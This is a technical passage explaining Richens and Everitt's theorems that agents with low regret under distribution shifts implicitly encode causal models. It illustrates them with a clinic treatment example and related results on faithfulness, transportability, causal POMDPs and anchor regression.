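The same procedure works on a doctor whose causal model is wrong. The doctor with the reversed network keeps treating under do(X=0), so the onlooker needs a reference intervention that makes treatment a mistake, such as do(X=0, Y=0). The doctor switches when the weight on do(X=0) is 8/9, which implies a gain of 0.05 and a probability of 45% for Y. Under do(X=1) the doctor switches at 4/9, which again implies 45%. The onlooker therefore recovers the doctor's reversed network.

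The indifference points therefore reveal the probabilities that the agent acts on. If the agent is optimal, these must be the true probabilities, because it changes its decision exactly where the actual expected utilities cross.

Decision theorists have long studied how to recover beliefs from choices as a problem in its own right. Leonard Savage showed that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, they determine probabilities and a utility function, and the person acts as if maximising expected utility. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, extends this approach to causal beliefs, with axioms that are equivalent to the existence of a unique causal graph representing the person's preferences. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, show that if a person's preferences between interventions satisfy their axioms, there is a causal model, a set of probabilities for the outside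 factors, and a utility function for which the person prefers interventions with higher expected utility. They also work out when the causal model is unique.

These results require only that choices be coherent, and they infer the utility function along with the beliefs. Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given and require that the choices be the best available. A later theorem by Richens and colleagues is also about the true environment rather than the agent's beliefs. Their reason is that an observer may be able to find beliefs and goals that fit an agent acting completely at random, but this wouldn't show that acting at random requires a model of the world.

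### How one decision can contain so much

An optimal policy depends only on how each shift affects the expected utility of each decision. Even so, the optimal policies under these shifts determine every causal relation among the ancestors of utility, including relations between variables that neither the agent nor the onlooker observes. Algorithms that learn causal structure usually have to measure the responses of many variables to interventions, but here the response of the decision alone is enough.

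The doctor answers each question with only a yes or a no, but the onlooker can ask about infinitely many mixtures, and so can measure the point where the answer changes as precisely as they like. They then use the utility table to convert that number into a probability. They can even learn a relation between two hidden variables this way, because some shift makes the expected utilities depend on it.

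The onlooker can also use the recovered network to answer questions unrelated to the original task. Suppose a surgeon at the same clinic is considering an operation that helps only patients who have X without Y. The doctor's treatment decisions never concerned this operation, but the onlooker can use the network to work out when it would be worthwhile under any shift. Richens and Everitt conclude that optimal policies for one objective under all shifts are enough to find optimal policies for every other objective that depends on the same variables.

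Recovery would work even if the agent retrained after each shift. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor prescribes pain relief to patients with two hidden diseases. After each shift, the doctor might give the drug to patients at random, see whose symptoms improve, and settle on the better policy. The onlooker could then recover the network connecting the diseases, even if the doctor didn't know they existed. But the causal information would come from new experiments after each shift, so Richens and Everitt rule out retraining when they conclude that an agent has already learned a causal model.

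### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl's three levels of questions are association, intervention and counterfactuals. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that these levels are almost always distinct. For a given true model, a level collapses into a lower one if every model that matches the truth on all questions at the lower level also matches it on all questions at the higher one. The paper's causal hierarchy theorem states that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of containing such a collapse. This confirms Pearl's claim that lower-level information cannot, in general, settle higher-level questions.

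The result is even stronger between the first two levels, association and intervention, because observed frequencies never determine the effects of all interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with patients of whom half take a treatment and half recover, with no correlation between the two. These records fit a treatment that does nothing, but they also fit one that works. Suppose each patient has two hidden traits, A and B, each present half the time and independent of the other. Patients take the treatment if they have both traits or neither, and those with trait A recover either way. The treatment would also cure patients who have only trait B, but these patients never take it. The records look exactly as they would for a useless treatment, yet giving it to everyone would raise the recovery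 rate from 50% to 75%.

Theorem 1 is consistent with this, even though the onlooker only observes what an agent does and ends up with a full causal model. A fact about the best decision under do(X=0) is already a fact about an intervention, so the onlooker starts at the second level and stays there. Theorem 1 shows that a small part of the second level is enough to recover all of it. Richens and Everitt call such a part "L2-complete", where L2 is the level of intervention. In slides presenting the result, they call it the Causal Learning Theorem and write it as an equation between the queries about optimal policies for a single task and the whole of L2. The equation holds for the variables that the theorem covers, the ancestors of utility. It is an open question which other limited sets of facts about interventions would also be enough.

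Neither theorem implies the other. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that a causal model is necessary only in a trivial sense. Anyone who can answer every question about observations and interventions has a causal model, because the answers amount to one. Like Pearl's original hierarchy, the theorem does not settle whether good decisions require a causal model. Theorem 1 does not restrict the data from which an agent learns its policies.

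Together, however, they limit what an agent can learn from records alone. Suppose an algorithm must choose a policy for do(X=0) from the clinic's records, which fit the true network and the reversed one equally well. Treating everyone loses 0.20 per patient if X causes Y, and treating no one loses 0.05 if Y causes X. No policy is optimal in both cases, so the algorithm needs further assumptions or data.

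Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden in transfer learning, the branch of machine learning that applies knowledge from one setting to another. A little data from the new setting may be enough to solve it. Suppose the algorithm learns that an intervention has removed Y from every patient, and it can see what share of them have X. If the share is still 50%, Y does not cause X. If it has fallen to 27%, the reversed network was right.

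## How does the model's error shrink as the agent's regret falls?

Real agents make mistakes, so a result about perfect agents alone would have little practical use. Theorem 2 of Richens and Everitt covers agents whose regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, in the same kind of task as before. From the policies of such an agent, an onlooker can construct an approximate network M′ = (P′, G′) in which

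|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable the theorem covers. The bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and it grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. "Small" here means small compared with the expected utility of the best policy, when utility runs from 0 to 1.

An agent's decisions are guaranteed to carry information about the causal model only if its regret is below some limit. In the clinic, a doctor who tosses a coin for every patient never has a regret above 0.4 under any shift, but the coin tosses carry no information about X or Y.

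### From regret to error

The onlooker still mixes the shift of interest with a reference intervention and looks for the weight q at which the agent changes its decision. Take the decision that suits the reference intervention. Let Δ₀ be the known gain from that decision under the reference intervention, and Q the unknown gain from it under the shift. At weight q, the gain is

q × Q + (1 − q) × Δ₀ = Δ₀ × (1 − q/q_crit).

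An optimal agent switches when this reaches zero. An agent with a regret of up to δ may switch as soon as the gain has fallen to δ, or hold out until it has fallen to −δ. The switch can therefore come anywhere between

q_crit × (1 − δ/Δ₀) and q_crit × (1 + δ/Δ₀).

The onlooker sees only the actual switching point, q̃. Using it in place of q_crit gives the estimate Q̃ = Δ₀ × (1 − 1/q̃), which must satisfy

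(Q − δ)/(1 − δ/Δ₀) ≤ Q̃ ≤ (Q + δ)/(1 + δ/Δ₀).

When δ is small, each end of this range differs from Q by about δ × (1 − Q/Δ₀), which equals δ/q_crit. The error is proportional to regret because the gain is linear in q, so moving the switch twice as far from the right place doubles the agent's loss.

In the formula, a larger Δ₀ also gives a smaller error, so a good reference intervention is one under which a mistake loses a lot of utility. If δ is as large as Δ₀, the agent may never make the decision that suits the reference intervention, and the onlooker may learn nothing. So δ has to be small compared with Δ₀ as well as with the best achievable utility.

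The onlooker then has to turn Q into a probability, using the formula from the exact proof:

P(c′ | pa) = (Q − β(c″)) / (β(c′) − β(c″)).

The error in Q is divided by the denominator, a slope that measures how much the gain changes when the variable goes from one value to the other. If the variable is a direct cause of utility, and utility's other causes are fixed, the β terms come straight from the utility table and contain no error. For a more remote cause, the onlooker computes the β terms from tables already estimated. The errors in those tables are proportional to δ, so the errors in the β terms are too. The ratio is again off by an amount proportional to δ, as long as the slope is not zero. Richens and Everitt extend the linear bound to the whole network by working backwards one variable at a time.

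### The clinic with an imperfect doctor

Suppose the doctor's regret is at most 0.06 under every shift. In the unshifted clinic, treating everyone is 0.15 better than treating no one, so this doctor is competent but far from perfect.

Under do(X=0), an optimal doctor switches at q_crit = 0.75. The reference intervention has Δ₀ = 0.6, so the imperfect doctor may switch anywhere from 0.675 to 0.825. The onlooker's estimate of the gain then falls between −0.29 and −0.13, and the estimate of how common Y is without X falls between 0.11 and 0.27, compared with a true value of 0.20.

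The table gives the same calculation for all four measurements, with the reference interventions used in the exact case. The last two columns show the range of possible estimates.

| Shift | True probability | Δ₀ | Slope | Error per unit of regret | Estimate if δ = 0.06 | Estimate if δ = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X=0) | P(Y=1) = 0.20 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
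| do(X=1) | P(Y=1) = 0.70 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.54 to 1.00 | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| do(Y=0) | P(X=1) = 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 0 to 0.91 | 0.45 to 0.54 |
| do(Y=1) | P(X=1) = 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0 to 1 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

At a regret of 0.06, the onlooker learns a fair amount about Y and almost nothing about X. With Y fixed, X changes the gain from treating by only 0.2, so even a large mistake about how common X is would add little to the doctor's regret.

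The onlooker can get a better estimate of P(X=1) by leaving Y free. The gain is then −0.2 for patients without X and 0.5 for those with it, because having X also makes Y more likely. The slope rises to 0.7. If the onlooker knew the table for Y exactly and used do(X=0, Y=0) as the reference intervention, the estimate would fall between 0.40 and 0.64. But the figures −0.2 and 0.5 are also estimates, based on the first two rows of the table. If all three errors take their worst possible values, the range widens to 0.22–0.85.

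### Which arrows the onlooker can be sure of

With an imperfect agent, a change in a variable's recovered probabilities when the onlooker resets another variable might be an error and not a sign of an arrow. Richens and Everitt therefore compute, for each measurement, an interval that is certain to contain the truth. Given the observed switching point q̃, the true Q lies between

Δ₀ × (1 − (1 + δ/Δ₀)/q̃) and Δ₀ × (1 − (1 − δ/Δ₀)/q̃).

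The recovered graph includes an arrow only if the intervals for two settings of the possible cause do not overlap. This rules out false arrows, because if there is no effect, both intervals contain the same true value and must overlap. The graph can still lack a true arrow if the effect is small enough for the errors to hide it.

At δ = 0.06, the onlooker is sure to find the arrow from X to Y. Even with the most misleading switching points the doctor could have, the interval for Y without X ends no higher than 0.35 and the interval for Y with X starts no lower than 0.38, so the two can't overlap. At δ = 0.08, these limits become 0.39 and 0.30, so the intervals may overlap, and the onlooker would then have to leave the arrow out.

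Richens and Everitt call the missing arrows weak, but they are weak only relative to the regret. Having X raises the probability of Y by 50 percentage points, which few people would call weak. Whether an arrow is missed also depends on the reference intervention. If the onlooker measured do(X=1) against do(X=0, Y=0), where a mistake means a regret of 0.4 rather than 0.2, the lower limit at δ = 0.08 would be 0.40, just enough to keep the arrow.

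This test requires the onlooker to know a bound on the agent's regret. Without one, the estimated probabilities still approach the true ones as regret falls, but the onlooker can't tell at any stage which differences are real.

### Irregular behaviour

An optimal agent almost always has only one decision open to it. An imperfect agent can choose in more ways, and the published proof does not cover all of them. The proof assumes that the agent chooses without randomness, which *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also points out, and that the agent has a single switching point. When the agent observes something, such as a test result, the proof also applies the regret bound to each observation separately, although regret is defined as an average over observations. The linear rate seems to hold without any of these assumptions.

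A doctor with a regret of up to 0.06 under do(X=0) may not have a single switching point, and could go back and forth between treating and not treating while q is between 0.675 and 0.825. But this doctor must treat everyone when q is below that range and no one when q is above it. Any change of decision that the onlooker finds by repeatedly halving the interval therefore lies within the range, and the same bounds apply.

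Suppose instead that the agent chooses at random among m decisions. The most likely decision has a probability of at least 1/m, so if it fell short of the best decision by more than m × δ, the agent's regret would exceed δ. The onlooker can therefore ignore the other decisions and treat the agent as deterministic, with a regret of at most m × δ. For the doctor, who has two decisions, this at most doubles the regret in the formulas.

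The bound on average regret is enough to keep the switch within the same range even when the doctor observes a test result. If very few patients test positive, a doctor could treat them badly and still have a low average regret. But the quantity Q that the onlooker measures after a positive result weights the gain by how often that result occurs, and the doctor's loss on positive results, weighted in the same way, can't exceed the total regret δ.

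### No single rate for all environments

The figures for the clinic depend on its utilities and probabilities, and in other environments the errors can be far larger for the same regret. Suppose treatment raises utility from 0.5 to 1 for patients with condition C₁ and lowers it from 0.5 to 0 for patients without C₁. C₁ has a cause C₂, which has a cause C₃, and so on back to C₁₀. Each cause raises the probability of its effect from 25% to 75%.

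Changing C₁ from 0 to 1 changes the gain from treating by 1. The same change in C₂ changes the gain by only 0.5, in C₃ by 0.25, and in C₁₀ by 1/512. The onlooker divides by these slopes, so each step back along the chain roughly doubles the error. With a regret of 0.001, the onlooker can recover the table for C₁ to within 0.002, but the estimate of how common C₁₀ is could be off by about 0.5, before counting the errors inherited from the other tables.

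A better procedure would not solve this. Suppose a doctor believes that 75% of patients have C₁₀ when the true figure is 25%, and is right about everything else. Under any mixture of local interventions, this doctor misjudges the gain from treating by less than 0.001, so the doctor's regret is also below 0.001 even though the model is wrong by 0.5.

In any one environment the slopes are fixed, so the error goes to zero as regret does. But no value of δ above zero guarantees a given accuracy in every environment, because lengthening the chain or weakening a single link permits the same error at an even lower regret.

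Statisticians make the same distinction when they study large samples. In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) considered tests of whether one variable causes another, using only observational data. A test is pointwise consistent if, for each possible true distribution, its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if there is also a sample size, fixed in advance, that keeps this probability low whichever distribution is true, setting aside effects too small to matter. Only uniform consistency guarantees anything about a sample of a given size when the true distribution is unknown.

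Robins and colleagues proved that when there may be hidden common causes, pointwise consistent tests exist but uniformly consistent ones do not. In one of their examples, smoking (X) and disease (Y) have a hidden common cause (Z). The effects are linear, and all three variables are scaled to have variance 1. The correlation between X and Y is b + ac, where b is the effect of X on Y, and a and c are the effects of Z on X and Y. If b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the correlation is zero, although smoking has a large effect on disease.

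Researchers usually exclude such cases by assuming **faithfulness**, which means that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, never because effects happen to cancel. But faithfulness still allows effects that almost cancel. If c is −0.79, the correlation is 0.009, and the sample must reach about 12,000 before the typical sampling error is even that small. If c is −0.799, the sample must reach about 1.2 million. For any sample size, some faithful distribution has a correlation too small to detect reliably.

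Theorem 2 also gives only pointwise convergence, as regret falls rather than as the sample grows, but for a different reason. Robins and colleagues note that uniformly consistent tests exist for randomised experiments, because assigning the treatment at random removes the influence of hidden causes. The onlooker in Theorem 2 also relies on interventions but still gets no uniform rate. An experimenter records the outcome of interest directly, whereas this onlooker records only the agent's decision, which may hardly depend on the variable in question.

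### How common are the hard cases?

Theorem 2, like Theorem 1, excludes only environments with exact numerical coincidences. But an environment close to one of these exceptions can have a very small slope, so the model's error can be very large for a given regret.

Near-coincidences can be common even when exact ones have probability zero. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) showed this for linear models with Gaussian noise. They generated random graphs with ten variables, each connected to two others on average, and drew the strength of each effect at random between −1 and 1. In each model, they found the weakest correlation that the graph did not require to be zero, including correlations with other variables held constant. It was below 0.01 in magnitude in about 90% of the models and below 0.001 in about 70%.

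One reason is that signals can weaken along long paths. In a tree where every effect has a strength of at least c, the weakest signal can be as small as c raised to the length of the path, much as in the chain of ten conditions. Another reason is that when one variable affects another by two routes, the effects can nearly cancel even if each is strong. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak effects from their simulations, near-coincidences became much rarer in trees but hardly rarer in graphs with many alternative routes.

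We can't infer from these percentages how often Theorem 2 has a large constant, since they concern a different class of models and methods that learn from observation. Weakening along a path affects the onlooker in the same way, but cancellation should be less of a problem, because the onlooker can hold one route fixed while measuring the other. In the clinic, X affects the gain from treatment directly and also through Y. If the two effects cancelled, the onlooker would learn nothing about X from the measurement that leaves Y free, but the measurement that fixes Y would still have a slope of 0.2.

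A stronger assumption can restore a uniform guarantee. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) responded to the result of Robins and colleagues with an assumption that excludes some near-violations of faithfulness as well as exact ones, in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*. Uhler and colleagues describe this assumption as less demanding than excluding every weak correlation, but point out that the method must sometimes return "undecidable". A comparable assumption for Theorem 2 would set a minimum for the stakes and for the strength of every link, and a maximum for the number of variables. The error would then shrink at one rate across all environments that met the assumption, but the theorem would no longer cover almost all environments.

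### A simulation

Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated environments. Each had a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables joined by an arrow, with the arrow's direction, the probabilities and the utilities all chosen at random. The simulated agent picked at random when both decisions satisfied the regret bound, and otherwise made the best decision. Richens and Everitt then used the procedure to estimate the joint distribution and the arrow's direction from the agent's decisions.

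The regret bound is given as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. In the treatment example this difference is 0.15, so a 30% bound would allow a regret of up to 0.045. With a 30% bound, the algorithm found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The average error appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret.

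This is encouraging about typical agents, but it is a weak test of the worst case because the simulated agent's mistakes tend to cancel. Suppose the doctor tosses a coin whenever q is between 0.675 and 0.825. Over many values of q drawn at random between 0 and 1, the doctor treats 75% of the time on average, exactly as often as an optimal doctor would. The onlooker goes wrong mainly when there are too few draws, or when a shift leaves the two decisions so close that the coin-tossing range extends past q = 1. A doctor who consistently switches too late would cause the full error of Theorem 2. An agent with a systematic bias, such as a reluctance to stop treating, would behave more like this doctor than like the simulated agent.

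### From an accurate model to low regret

Theorem 3 goes in the other direction, from causal model to policy. If we know the exact causal network, we can find an optimal policy for any utility function of its variables, under any shift that replaces some of the probability tables. If we have an approximate network with every table entry within ε of the true value, we can find policies whose regret is at most proportional to ε, for small ε.

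The proof uses the policy that picks the decision with the highest expected utility, as calculated from the network. Small errors in the network's tables cause proportionally small errors in the joint distribution, and so in expected utility. These errors limit how much worse the chosen policy can be than the best one.

The misestimated network from the clinic shows how large the loss can be. It gives the probability of Y without X as 0.6 instead of 0.2, so ε is 0.4. Suppose an intervention removes X from every patient and flips Y. Then 80% of patients have Y, and treating them gains 0.40 on average. A doctor using the misestimated network expects only 40% to have Y and calculates a gain of zero. The doctor could therefore choose to treat no one, which gives a regret of 0.40.

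By Theorems 2 and 3, an approximate causal model is both necessary and sufficient for low regret under these shifts. Sufficiency is the stronger result, because an accurate model guarantees low regret at the same rate in all environments of a given size, whereas the rate at which low regret guarantees an accurate model depends on the environment. Suppose there are n binary variables, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a network has the right graph and errors of at most ε in its probability tables. Its joint distribution is then off by at most nε, and an agent that acts on it has regret of at most 2nε, whatever the probabilities and utilities are.

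This matters if someone wants to reuse a recovered model for another task. The doctor in the earlier example thinks that 75% of patients have C₁₀ when only 25% do. A specialist might gain 0.5 by treating a patient who has C₁₀ and lose 0.5 by treating one who does not. If the specialist relied on the doctor's model, they would treat everyone and lose 0.25 per patient on average, even though the model supports almost perfect decisions in the doctor's own task.

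The exact half of Theorem 3 was already known from transportability theory, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim began to develop in 2011. The theory gives conditions under which someone can work out the effect of a policy in a new setting by combining data from an old setting with knowledge of the causal graph and of what has changed. For many problems of this kind, the conditions are both necessary and sufficient. For example, suppose a hospital knows that X causes Y and has records from one clinic. If it learns that a new clinic differs only in how common X is, it can keep the old table for Y, replace the frequency of X, and compute the gain from treating in the new clinic.

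Those necessary conditions apply only to a reasoner whose assumptions are all partial knowledge of the causal network, so they do not show that every agent needs causal knowledge. A learning system may have other kinds of assumptions, such as a preference for simple functions or a built-in symmetry that makes it respond to an object the same way wherever it appears in an image.

Suppose a doctor has no view about what causes what, but follows a rule of thumb: stop treating whenever a prevention programme eliminates a related condition. Under do(X=0) the rule happens to be right, and the doctor has no regret. Transportability theory implies only that nobody could have derived the rule from the clinic's records without further assumptions. Theorem 2 applies even to this doctor, so if the doctor had enough rules of thumb to keep regret low under every mixture of interventions, an onlooker could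 recover an approximate causal network from those rules.

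## Which assumptions does the convergence need, and what happens without them?

The theorems of Richens and Everitt hold for a particular kind of agent and task. Their least important assumption is that the agent's decision leaves the world unchanged. It mainly simplifies the proofs, and Ceriscioli and Mohan have since removed it.

### The environment must affect the best decision

Convergence requires that the best policy depend on how common the various states of the environment are. Suppose a vitamin raises every patient's utility by 0.1, whichever conditions they have. A doctor can prescribe it to everyone with no regret under any shift, without knowing anything about X and Y.

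The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that observes too much. The treatment in the clinic helps patients who have Y and harms those who don't, whether or not they have X. If Y were a visible rash, a doctor who treated exactly the patients with a rash would have no regret under any shift, and wouldn't need to know how common rashes are or what causes them. More generally, Richens and Everitt show that if an agent observes every ancestor of utility, a single policy is optimal in all environments, so the agent can act optimally without a causal model.

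A laboratory test for Y is different because an intervention can make every result positive, even if the test is never wrong in ordinary use. The doctor then has to rely on how common Y is.

The onlooker would have to mask the rashes to learn anything from the doctor who sees them. According to the walkthrough *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, the proof needs masking because a suitable reference intervention may contradict what the agent sees. Hiding the rash allows do(Y=0) to make treatment a mistake, whereas nothing the onlooker does to X can make it one once the doctor has seen a rash.

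Masking is unnecessary for observations that affect utility only through the decision. If the onlooker makes every laboratory result positive and the doctor knows this, the results carry no information, so fixing them has the same effect as hiding them. But fixing the rash would also change the patient's health, so it can't replace hiding the rash. A doctor who has never had to work without seeing rashes may therefore have no causal model for the onlooker to recover.

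### Almost all environments

The theorems exclude environments with exact numerical coincidences. Richens and Everitt give an example in which utility is D + Y, where D is the decision, and X changes only how widely Y varies around zero. Expected utility then doesn't depend on X, so no decision reveals anything about X.

In this example the largest available D is always best, so the example also fails the previous assumption. If the gain from a decision depended on Y itself, the onlooker could expose X by replacing every negative value of Y with zero, because a wider spread would then give a higher average.

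The relevant coincidence is that Y adds the same amount to utility whatever the agent decides. In the clinic, a private room might likewise add 0.1 to a patient's utility, whether or not the doctor treats them. Having a private room would then be an ancestor of utility, but we could never learn from the doctor's choices how many patients have one.

Richens and Everitt point out that such cases have probability zero if the environment's parameters come from any smooth distribution. This is weak reassurance, because real environments contain many variables that are irrelevant to the decision. It is safer to read the theorem as guaranteeing recovery of only the part of the network that can affect the agent's choice.

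### The utility function

The onlooker uses the utility table to turn indifference points into probabilities. Without it, they can confuse the agent's goals with its beliefs. Suppose they know only that the doctor treats everyone in the unshifted clinic and stops under do(X=0). The true network explains this behavior, and so does the reversed network if treating a patient with neither condition lowers utility by 0.6 instead of 0.4. With that change, the expected gain from treating under the reversed network is 0.07 in the unshifted clinic and −0.06 under do(X=0).

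An onlooker who can use every mixture of interventions could tell these explanations apart. If the onlooker mixes do(X=0, Y=0) with do(X=0, Y=1), the interventions set every patient's condition, so the doctor's switching point depends only on the utilities. The doctor switches when 60% of patients undergo do(X=0, Y=0) if the cost is 0.4, and when 50% do if the cost is 0.6. Similar mixtures give the gain from treating in every state, up to a common scale that cancels out of the formula for the probabilities.

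So with two decisions and an optimal agent, knowing the utility function in advance seems convenient rather than necessary. It matters more when the agent is imperfect, because the onlooker must then compare the agent's regret with what is at stake in each decision, and both must be in the same units.

The onlooker needs to know that the agent has a fixed goal that its decisions matter to. Otherwise, even a doctor who tosses a coin for each patient could count as optimal. Richens and colleagues raised this worry about inferring goals and beliefs together.

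### A complete list of variables

The onlooker's list of variables must include all common causes, and the agent must cope with shifts in all of them.

Suppose, as in the earlier case, that X and Y share a genetic cause but neither affects the other, and that the clinic's records are unchanged. An onlooker who doesn't know about the gene would rightly find no effect in either direction, but would wrongly conclude that the conditions are unrelated. The resulting network, with X in 50% of patients and Y in 45%, implies that 22.5% have both, when the true figure is 35%.

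The doctor's choices would not reveal the mistake. In the clinic's utility table, having X adds 0.2 to the gain from treating whether or not the patient has Y, so the average gain depends only on how common each condition is. But the surgeon whose operation helps only patients who have X but not Y would expect 27.5% of patients to be suitable, when only 15% are.

### Every mixture of local interventions

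The assumption that the agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions is probably the hardest to meet in practice. The proof uses only some of these shifts, and never uses flips. For yes-or-no variables, it needs only masking and mixtures of two hard interventions, one that sets every variable and one that leaves some of them alone.

Even fewer shifts may be enough in a particular environment. Suppose the doctor handles mixtures of do(X=0), do(X=1), do(X=0, Y=1) and no change.

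1. Mixing do(X=0) with do(X=0, Y=1) shows that the gain under do(X=0) is −0.2, so 20% of patients without X have Y.
2. Mixing do(X=1) with do(X=0), whose gain is now known, gives a gain of 0.5, so 70% of patients with X have Y.
3. Mixing no change with do(X=0) gives a gain of 0.15 in the unshifted clinic, so half of all patients have X.

X affects Y and the network has no cycles, so Y cannot affect X, and the onlooker has recovered the whole network. But if the reversed network had been the true one, the doctor would have treated everyone under all four options and every mixture of them, and the onlooker would have learned very little. Which shifts are enough to recover the network depends on the environment, which the onlooker does not know in advance.

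Leaving out do(X=0, Y=1) is enough to make the result fail. Suppose a doctor believes that X and Y are unrelated and that 12 in 35 patients, about 34%, have Y. For any shift that affects only X, this doctor's estimate of the gain from treating is exactly two sevenths of the true gain. The estimate always has the right sign, so the doctor has no regret under any such shift. The onlooker therefore cannot tell whether X causes Y, but can still learn that half of all patients have X.

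Richens and Everitt expect this pattern to hold in general, so that agents robust to fewer shifts reveal some causal knowledge but not the full network. They leave open which smaller sets of shifts are enough.

These examples also assume that someone has already divided the world into variables such as X and Y. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports experiments with systems that had to work from raw, correlated sensor readings. When the systems had few interventions to learn from, acquiring robust causal representations proved "practically intractable".

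### Agents that are told what has changed

A policy oracle receives a description of each shift, which few real agents do. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem also covers an agent that keeps its regret low without one, because such an agent could be given the description and ignore it. The same is true of an agent that infers the shift and acts on its guess.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to agents that keep their regret low, which may be impossible without information about the shift. A doctor who observes nothing and is told nothing about the shift must treat the same share of patients, t, under every shift. The regret is 0.8 × (1 − t) if everyone has both conditions and 0.4 × t if everyone has neither. Treating two thirds of patients minimizes the worst-case regret, which is then about 0.27.

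An agent that isn't told about shifts has to detect them, and the policy oracle leaves this problem out. Real agents notice changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. The doctor in the clinic observes nothing about the patients and still responds to do(X=0), so the doctor must learn of the intervention by some route outside the causal graph. Adding a variable for the notice that announces each shift wouldn't remove the need for an outside route, because an intervention could falsify the notice and the doctor would need another way to learn of that.

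Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study an agent that has to work out the shift while it acts. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing the full state of the world. Their agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), the probability that the world is in state s and that shift σ has occurred. After an action and a new observation, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

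b′(s′, σ) ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σₛ b(s, σ) × P(s′ | s, action; σ).

For example, suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that nothing has changed and that someone has removed X from every patient (do(X=0)). The expected gain from treating is 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.20 = −0.025, so the doctor should not treat. Then the doctor learns that the last patient had Y, which has a probability of 45% if nothing has changed and 20% if X has been removed. The probability that nothing has changed rises to 69%, the expected gain becomes 0.04, and the doctor should start treating.

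A doctor who is 69% sure that nothing has changed, and thinks there is a 31% chance that do(X=0) has occurred, faces the same choice as one who knows that a random 31% of patients have undergone do(X=0). Mixtures of interventions are therefore less artificial than they look, since an agent that is unsure which shift has occurred has to weigh the possibilities in the same way. But the onlooker would have to know how sure the agent was to use its decisions in place of an oracle's.

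Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the agent's best achievable value remains a piecewise linear and convex function of its joint belief, the property that standard POMDP planning algorithms exploit. Their agent starts with a correct causal model, so the result shows how such a model helps an agent cope with unannounced shifts, but not whether the agent needs one.

They also point out that observations may never reveal which shift occurred. Suppose someone alters a fair coin so that it lands heads 75% of the time. The change might turn half of all tails into heads, or all tails into heads and half of all heads into tails.

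That ambiguity is harmless to anyone betting on the coin, because the odds are the same either way, but other ambiguities can be harmful. Suppose the doctor can see X but not Y. Removing Y from every patient doesn't change how common X is, so the doctor can't detect this shift by watching patients arrive. Treating the patients who have X gains 0.25 on average if nothing has changed and loses 0.10 if Y has been removed. Whatever share of them the doctor treats, the regret is at least 0.07 in one of the two cases. The doctor would eventually be able to detect the shift from the results of treatment, but learning from those results is the retraining that Richens and Everitt rule out.

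### Shifts of limited size

Statisticians have studied the related problem of choosing one prediction rule in advance and using it whatever shift occurs. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) traces one answer, using a causal model, to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who showed in 1943 that such models stay reliable under arbitrarily strong changes to anything except the quantity they predict. Real changes are usually milder, and *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) shows that the causal model is then often not the best predictor.

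Their main example works as follows, with a story added. A firm predicts sales V from advertising W. Hidden demand H raises both:

W = A + H + noise, V = W + 2H + noise.

A is a regional difference, equally likely to be 1 or −1. H and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. One more unit of advertising causes one more unit of sales, so the causal slope is 1. An ordinary regression gives a slope of 1.67, because advertising tends to be high when demand is high.

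Now suppose a shift replaces A with a fixed amount t. If the firm predicts sales as b × W, its mean squared error is

(b − 1)² × (t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1.

With the causal slope, b = 1, the error is 5 whatever t is. With the ordinary slope it is smaller than 5 as long as t is between −2 and 2. If t can be anything up to M in size, the slope with the lowest worst-case error is

b = 1 + 2/(M² + 2).

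| Largest shift M | Best slope | Its worst-case error | Error of the causal slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 1.29 | 4.43 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 4.96 | 5 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5 |

The best predictor therefore approaches the causal one as the possible shifts grow, but reaches it only in the limit. For any fixed M, even a firm that chose the best predictor would have a slope that differs from the causal effect.

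Anchor regression finds these compromises from unshifted data. It splits the prediction error into a part that A can predict and a remainder, then weights the first part by γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the weighted sum equals the worst-case error over shifts in directions in which A already varies, up to a size that grows with √γ. In the example, γ = 5 protects against shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. The slope approaches the causal one as γ goes to infinity, provided that A affects sales only through advertising. If A also affects sales directly or through hidden demand, the method still gives robust predictions, but the data no longer identify the causal slope.

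Which variables shift also matters. If demand H shifts by t instead, the causal slope has an error of 5 + 4t² and the ordinary slope has an error of about 3.2 + 1.8t², so the causal slope is worse for shifts of any size. As these shifts grow, the best slope approaches 3. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also warn that a causal predictor does not protect against arbitrary shifts.

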